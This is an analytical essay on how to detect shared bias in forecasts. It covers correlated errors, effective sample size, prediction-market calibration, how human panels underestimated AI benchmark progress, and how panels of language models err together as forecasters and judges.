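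Unbiased forecasts can look biased if they are tested only on the questions that have resolved so far. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by the end of 2030, and forecasters correctly give each a 50% chance. If 20 of the events have happened by the end of 2027, those questions have resolved as "yes". None can have resolved as "no" yet, so the forecasters seem to have given 50% to events that always happen. Similarly, among projects that started recently, only the quick ones have finished, which makes forecasts of project length look too long. The solution is to test only questions whose deadline has passed, and projects from a period old enough that nearly all have ended.

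### Twenty questions and one trend

Suppose a panel forecasts how much solar power each of 20 countries will install over the next five years, and every country installs more than the panel's median forecast. If the 20 results were independent, an unbiased panel would have less than one chance in a million of being too low every time. But all 20 depend on the price of solar panels. If the price falls unexpectedly fast, all 20 forecasts are likely to be too low.

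Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two questions, and s² the variance of each error. The variance of the average error over n questions is s²[r + (1 − r)/n], the same form as the earlier formula for n forecasters answering one question. Comparing it with s²/n, the variance for independent questions, gives the *effective sample size*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A later section uses this formula for panels of judges. The table applies it to the 20 countries and also gives the chance that an unbiased panel with bell-shaped errors would forecast too low for all 20.

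| Correlation between questions | Effective number of questions | Chance of being too low on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | less than 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the 20 questions contain little more information about bias than a single question would. Asking about another 100 countries would barely help, because the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/r, or 1.25.

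The 20 errors alone aren't enough to detect this problem. Suppose they average −10% of the installed amount, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The usual formula gives a standard error of 12/√20, or 2.7 points, which makes the bias look almost certain. But the panel price has nearly the same effect in every country, so it shifts the average and adds little to the differences between countries. If the correlation between countries' errors is 0.8, the observed variance of 144 is only a fifth of the full variance of 720. The standard error of the average is then √(720 × 0.81), or about 24 points, so an average error of −10% could easily be due to chance.

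The panel may be biased about solar power, perhaps consistently underestimating how far prices will fall. But a single price surprise is only one observation, as the workshop fire was, so we need to check other periods or other technologies to tell a consistent bias from bad luck.

The best approach is to group questions by what drives them, calculate each group's average error and apply the tests to those averages. Sixty questions about six unrelated trends become six observations. The probability that all six averages fall on the same side by chance is 2/64, or about 3%, which is respectable evidence of shared bias but far from one in a million. Repeated forecasts of the same question belong in the same group, and questions that resolve in the same year may too if one recession or war could affect them all.

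The same caution applies to DEMETER. Each point on the map has about 29,000 six-hourly values, but they come from only 40 starting dates, and a forecast that is too warm on Monday will probably be too warm on Tuesday.

### One million questions

A team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University tested crowd forecasts on a much larger scale in *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, PNAS, 2026). They analysed about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people bet real or play money, and from the forecasting site Metaculus.

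The researchers mainly checked calibration, meaning whether events with a forecast of 70% happened about 70% of the time, and overall they did. The economist Alex Tabarrok found this unsurprising and commented, "Can't beat that," in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report from NEWSru.co.il. Accuracy improved after that mostly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

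But NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still have these biases, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the small and large projects. Anyone who trusted the platforms' forecasts about wars because of their overall record would expect too many of the events they forecast to happen. A bias in one domain can also be too small to notice in the overall results if that domain contributes only a small share of the questions.

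To correct a forecast, we need to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. If conflict events forecast at 20% happen 18% of the time, the bias hardly matters to most decisions, but if they happen 10% of the time, the forecast is twice as high as it should be. The bias also has to be measured in a domain that matches the question. Technology is a much broader class than AI, so it would be rash to lower every AI forecast because of the result for technology in general.

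Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor standard for judging prediction markets. In a sport without draws, half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A market that always gave one team a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The first market scores 0.25 and the second 0.01.

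Decker is right about usefulness, but the Brier score is less helpful for finding a shared bias because it drops the sign of the error. For events that happen half the time, forecasts of 60% and 40% get the same score. To see which way a crowd leans, we still need to compare its average probability with how often the events happened, one domain at a time.

Even a million questions may provide few independent tests of a particular bias. One war can produce hundreds of contracts about ceasefires, strikes and captured towns, and one national polling error can affect every contract on an election. Ten years of data include few major wars and elections. If the platforms' probabilities were too high in most of the separate conflicts, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting bias about military conflict than errors confined to one or two crises.

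## Human forecasts of AI capabilities

On prediction platforms, the probabilities for technology events have been too high on average. But AI systems have more often done better than the median forecaster expected than worse. There are important exceptions, and a wrong median doesn't show that every forecaster was wrong. For each set of forecasts, we need to check whether the outcome was beyond all the point forecasts, beyond all the group medians, or only in an improbable part of the pooled distribution.

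### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The hydrogen and Maths Olympiad forecasts mentioned earlier came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months of 2022. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

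Four of those outcomes were AI test results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's calculation of the probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
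| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Maths Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read these figures as pooled probabilities of a result at least that good, all four outcomes were above both groups' medians, since both groups gave each one less than a 50% chance. The experts' central 80% intervals, which exclude the top and bottom 10%, contained every outcome except the Olympiad result. The superforecasters' intervals contained only the QuALITY score. The figures don't show the highest individual forecasts, so some participants may have expected all four results.

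All four outcomes happened. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of this. But they weren't independent, because the same improvement in AI models lifted all the scores. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

Even that may be too harsh, because the Olympiad question was about the year of the first gold medal and could have resolved by 2025 only if the medal came early. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. Without the Olympiad question, the upper limits rise to 7.2% for the superforecasters and 21.4% for the experts. The superforecasters' miss is still fairly surprising, but the experts' could easily be bad luck.

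Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and they expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air. These machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both AI and these climate questions, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

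The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The comparison covers all the topics together, so we can't tell from it how well the trend rule would have done on AI. The no-change rule would clearly have done very badly on the four AI tests.

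### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the same institute began to survey a standing panel about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, people give 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, so we can check the spread of each forecast as well as its central estimate. Across those questions, disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the pooled variance, and the experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%.

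One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. The panel forecast the best AI score on its three main tiers. The record at the time was 19%.

| End of year | Experts' median | Middle half of experts | Typical expert's 75th percentile | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3–37.5% | 41.3% | 27% |
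| 2027 | 55% | 41.3–70% | 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 93% | 50% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. This was above the median forecasts of the experts and the public, and superforecasters had predicted much the same as the experts. At least three-quarters of the experts' point forecasts were too low. But a typical expert thought there was a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so the pooled distribution comfortably covered the outcome. The range of point forecasts very likely covered it too, because a quarter of a large panel said 37.5% or more.

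The later forecasts look much worse. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance that the record would reach 93% by the end of 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Part of that jump may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the group corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed five in June 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts the original number of problems at 290 and reports a score of 50% on that version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board.

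A score of 94% on the remaining 285 problems means about 268 correct answers. In the most extreme case, all 123 corrected problems would have counted as wrong under the old version, leaving 145 correct answers out of 290, or 50%. That would be slightly below the experts' median for the end of 2027 instead of far above it. The score on the old version would probably have been somewhere between 50% and 94%, and even 50% in 2026 would be well ahead of the pace the experts expected. But the size of their miss is uncertain, because the panel made its forecasts before anyone had found the errors.

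The panel did worse on the next test. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025. On either figure, AI reached the expert median for 2030 about five years early.

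However, the 33% was five correct answers out of 15. A reader commented on the report that the four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points, so luck could account for much of the difference from 14%. The forecasters should have allowed for some of this luck, because the question was about the highest score by any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. At least a quarter of the superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030, so the range of point forecasts for that year easily covers 33%.

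The panel also forecast the *80% time horizon*, a measure of how long a software task AI can handle. A model with a three-hour time horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

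AI had thus passed the public's median before the survey closed, and it had more than seven months left to pass the other two groups' medians. Todd had forecast six hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track. If so, all three group medians will be too low, though at least one individual forecast won't. Superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030 and the public in 2037.

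Adding different kinds of experts did little to widen the range of the panel's views. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Adding the public wouldn't have helped much either. American households may have helped an expert panel bracket the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, but on AI the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in only 21%.

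### A famous mathematics problem, 28 years early

The largest miss comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

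The median was about 28 years too late, but it doesn't follow that all the researchers were. With more than 1,000 answers, some were probably much earlier. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how wide the disagreement can be. In 2025, its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. From these quartiles, the experts' average probability must have been at least 20%, so the pooled forecast gave the event a reasonable chance within five years. (The panel's question was also easier to satisfy than the researchers', because it counted substantial help.)

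Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same level of AI can move the median date by ten to 15 years. Their finding concerns forecasts of human-level AI, but even a 15-year shift would leave the researchers' median at 2039.

Most long-range forecasts haven't resolved, so we can't calculate their errors, but we can look at how people revise them. If forecasters make good use of what they know, their next revision should be about as likely to go one way as the other. A group that keeps moving in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to new information. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also raised its estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-level scale of technologies' impact, the average forecast rose by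 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters in nine months. But most participants changed their forecasts by one level or less, while 15% raised theirs by more than that and 11% lowered theirs by more than that.

### Which groups came closest?

Todd compared how well several groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

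This ranking is plausible but rough. Todd picked the questions, and several of the clearest misses are in maths and programming, where AI improved especially quickly. Company leaders also tend to make statements that are hard to score. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues list many such statements but say they can't compare them directly with the panel's forecasts.

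Todd, who is also on the panel, graded five of their own forecasts. Three outcomes were inside Todd's intervals, and the other two were much higher than Todd had expected. One of those two was FrontierMath, for which Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes that other forecasters could easily have shared. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. Second, Todd thought about low benchmark scores in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, someone who expects another ten points will forecast 30%, but if the score doubles again it will be 40%. Scores can't keep doubling for long because they stop at 100%, so the same habit could make later forecasts too high.

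### Forecasters who expected faster progress

A different group did well on many of the same questions. Around the end of 2024, the forecasting project AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and X followers to predict AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives Epoch AI's results. Its last column covers only the 111 to 149 people per question who gave a valid 80% interval.

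| Question | Latest value given | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
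| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Five of the seven medians were too low and two were too high, but by a sign test this is no evidence of a shared bias. Two of the five low medians were almost exactly right. The intervals were about the right width. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of them contained the outcome, compared with the intended 80%.

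The worst miss was on the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which was $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast. Even so, 57.7% of the people who gave an interval had the outcome inside it. If their intervals left 10% on each side, each of them gave at least a 10% chance to revenue that high or higher. The chance in the pooled distribution of everyone who gave an interval was then at least 5.8%, which puts the outcome inside the pool's central 90% interval.

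Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure that the forecasters shared. It was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the forecasters had expected the same proportional growth from the correct figure, their median would have been about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure could explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

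The accurate median for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that by the end of 2024, o3 had beaten the median forecast made before the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that this earlier median was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and that the median after the announcement was about 10 points above it. Combining the two sets of answers gave an accurate median of 40% because they bracketed the outcome, which happened only because o3 was announced partway through the survey.

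Other forecasters also overreacted. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a page on a forecasting site, records an early estimate of 65.7% from 15 people, with a middle half from 52% to 78.5%. The outcome, 40.7%, was well below that range. A later version of the page has 42.4% from 22 people. Averaging the early Metaculus estimate with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 31% gives about 48%, which is closer to the outcome than either.

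The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high for a different reason. Some respondents reasoned that benchmark scores climb quickly once they are on the steep part of the curve, and expected this one to end up near its ceiling. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and could not say for certain why progress stopped at about 81%. The forecasts for Cybench were too low, partly because many respondents expected AI companies to hold back high scores to avoid the scrutiny that strong hacking ability would bring.

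On the AI research benchmarks, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. If these probabilities were right and the events were independent, this would happen about 12% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the probabilities were too low.

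### AI 2027 on the other side of the truth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within about three years. It includes many numbers that people can check. Two of the scenario's writers estimate how fast the real world moved compared with the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

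They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The result also depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives equal weight to broad categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions from the same February data gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Todd puts the pace at 70–90%. All of these are below 100%, so progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but not by a huge margin.

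The scenario overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It had an AI company being worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI was slightly too low, at $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion. The revenue gap then grew. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd says that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

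A scenario is also a different kind of forecast from a median. Todd describes *AI 2027* as its authors' most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. If delays can be long but progress can only be a little faster than expected, the most likely date is earlier than the median. Reality will then usually be slower than the scenario even if the authors are well calibrated, so a pace of 75% doesn't by itself show that their beliefs were biased.

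The scenario erred in the other direction, so an ensemble that combined its forecasts with those of cautious experts would have been more likely to include the actual outcome in its range for SWE-bench Verified or the general pace of progress. That range would still have been too low for revenue in September 2026, which even the scenario underestimated.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

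Forecasters expected too much of AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects on which they had about five years' experience on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. All three groups' average forecasts were for a speedup, so no weighted average of them could have predicted a slowdown. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

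This shared error is striking, but the forecasts were all checked against one result, from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, so they don't amount to three independent misses. In a larger follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that the original developers who came back took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original forecasters may therefore have been right to expect a speed-up, but too early.

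The trial's result is consistent with a revision by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who have lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

### Where the lean recurs and where it reverses

The evidence that forecasts run too low is strongest for difficult maths and programming tests when the forecasters are broad panels of experts, superforecasters or the public. The pattern appeared in forecasts from both 2022 and 2025. But scores on all the tests rose with the same few leading models, so the missed medians count as two or three separate observations, one for each period of rapid progress, rather than a dozen.

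The tendency to forecast too low is much weaker among people who follow AI closely. Most of the AI Digest medians were close or only moderately low, and the early Metaculus forecast was far too high. Forecasts also tended to be too high for SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already above 70% and had less room to rise.

Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's effects on the world as well as its capabilities. They overestimated its effect in the developer trial and the AI Digest forecast of public concern, but the AI Digest respondents, the superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated revenue. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. (Todd may turn out to be an exception, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies.) Use of AI at work also grew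 faster than most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected, reaching 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025 instead of 4%. Part of that miss may again come from an old starting figure. The panel saw an estimate of 2% for late 2024, which a newer version of the same research has replaced with a range centred on 4.1%.

Most forecasters have been about right so far about AI's effects on the wider economy. Todd notes that they expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there haven't been any.

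Too few forecasts have been resolved to estimate the size of the bias reliably, and Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Whether to adjust the next forecast upwards depends on the size of the bias as well as its direction (discussed in the section on correction). We also can't use accuracy on next year's benchmarks to decide whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

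## Panels of language models as forecasters and judges

Language models are an easy way to enlarge a panel, because anyone can put the same question to ten of them in a minute. Researchers use such panels to forecast events and to judge the answers of other AI systems. However, even models from competing companies may share biases, and adding models with the same bias as the existing panel won't bring the combined answer closer to the truth.

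### Which way the models lean

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models from eight companies 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Each model separately estimated the chance of the good outcome and of the bad one, which should add up to 100%. The score is their sum minus 100, so a model that gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing scores +10.

All 16 models had scores clearly different from zero. Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models with positive scores optimistic. Those scores ranged from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). They call the other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

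The labels imply more than the score shows. A model that gives a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing also scores +10, although it is more pessimistic than the one above. A model that gives an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing scores zero, even if only half of such students pass. A positive score does show that a model overestimates the chance of whichever outcome the question names, good or bad. That still matters for forecasting, because most forecasting questions are about how likely a named event is.

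The lean seems to depend heavily on post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after this stage. Scores fell by 6 to 16 points for all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points for all four Llama models. So models with opposite leans exist, and a panel that included both kinds could in principle cancel out their leans with the right weights.

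Questions with known outcomes give a more direct test. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three gave the events too high a probability, by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points on average. An equal average of the three is therefore 11 points too high, and no weighted average with non-negative weights can reduce the bias below the 7.1 points of Claude alone. Some of the events happened before the models were trained, so their training data may have included the answers, but Spiro argues that this would make the measured bias too small.

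In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when various scientific advances would appear, using advances published after each model's training data ended. All six tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

Part of this delay probably comes from the choice of questions, because every advance in the test had appeared by March 2026. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a model correctly gives an advance an equal chance of appearing in each of the next four years. Its median date is the end of 2026. A test like this one would include the advance only if it appeared by March 2026, so the model would look at least nine months late. Judging forecasts of project length only by finished projects creates the same problem.

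Wu and colleagues also wrote some questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which avoids the problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI uses a computer, was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted. That is only one question, but the miss is in the same direction and resembles the human misses on AI benchmarks in the previous section.

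On yes-or-no questions about the scientific advances, two of the six models (GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3) leaned towards "yes", three leaned towards "no", and DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It overestimated the probability of the Metaculus events, but it tended to answer "no" to questions about scientific advances and typically dated the advances two years too late. Subtracting 12 points from all its probabilities to correct the bias measured on Metaculus would probably make its science forecasts worse, so we have to measure a model's bias on the kind of question we want to ask.

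### How many votes a panel is worth

Nine models that tend to be wrong on the same questions count for fewer than nine independent votes, even if the panel has no common lean. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

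Kohli then recorded each judge's errors as ones and its correct answers as zeros, and calculated the correlation between every two judges. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391. The *effective number of votes* of k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the formula used earlier for the 20 solar forecasts, with judges in place of questions. For the nine judges it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so their average error rate varies from question to question about as much as it would with 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

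The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. (A user without the correct answers wouldn't know which judge was best, so this comparison is a little unfair to the panel.)

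How hard a pair is for people explains little of the judges' tendency to err together. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, and the average correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but did not all give the same answer. When the whole panel was wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

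As with human forecasters, weighting the judges by reliability hardly helped. When Kohli weighted them by accuracy, using human labels that a real user often wouldn't have, the panel improved from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone lowered the result to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes.

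Like the covariances discussed earlier, the effective number of votes doesn't reflect a constant bias. A panel could have nine effective votes and still make forecasts that are ten points too high on average, so we also need the signed errors.

Correlations between forecasting errors also need more care than correlations between judges' mistakes, because each model's error is its probability minus the same outcome, which is always 0 or 1. The shared outcome creates a correlation by itself. Suppose two models independently choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen 30% of the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.21 and the probabilities a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. In Spiro's study, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, that makes them worth 1.2 votes,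 and Spiro concludes that they act as a single oracle with some noise. The models may well reason alike, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't prove it. The average errors of 7 to 14 points are better evidence of a shared problem.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to take the questions that two models both get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would agree on 33%. Among 349 models on the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed on 42%, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance,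 but a majority vote suffers just as much when models choose the same wrong answer for that reason.

More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but we should expect other good models to share more of the mistakes that remain.

This distorts the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues treated a judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same one, so judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a correct answer as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves. Checking some grades against human labels can correct for this, as a later section explains.

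### The ceiling on choosing among answers

Many systems choose one of the models' answers instead of averaging them. Some take a majority vote, and others use a *router*, a program that sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. No such system can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of these questions, the system's accuracy is at most 1 − β, so it can exceed the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus β.

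*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured β, the rate at which all models fail together, for 67 models from 21 providers, including most of the leading models of June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model solved 83.6% of the problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have solved 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points.

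Real routers capture little of the possible gain. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, Chen trained a router that captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two other trained routers, both more elaborate, did worse than always using the best overall model. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it picked that same model for every question and so gained nothing.

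The ceiling doesn't apply to averages, because an average can be right when every forecast is wrong, but only if some forecasts are too high and others too low.

The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate β when there are three or more models. The table shows an invented example with two pools of three models each and four questions.

| Question | Models wrong in pool A | Models wrong in pool B |
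|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, so all the correlations are zero. But β is zero in pool A and 25% in pool B.

Pool A has the higher ceiling but isn't necessarily the better panel. If the models that are wrong on a question all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote gets one question right in pool A and three in pool B. A low β only means that at least one model on the panel has the right answer, so we still need a way to tell which one.

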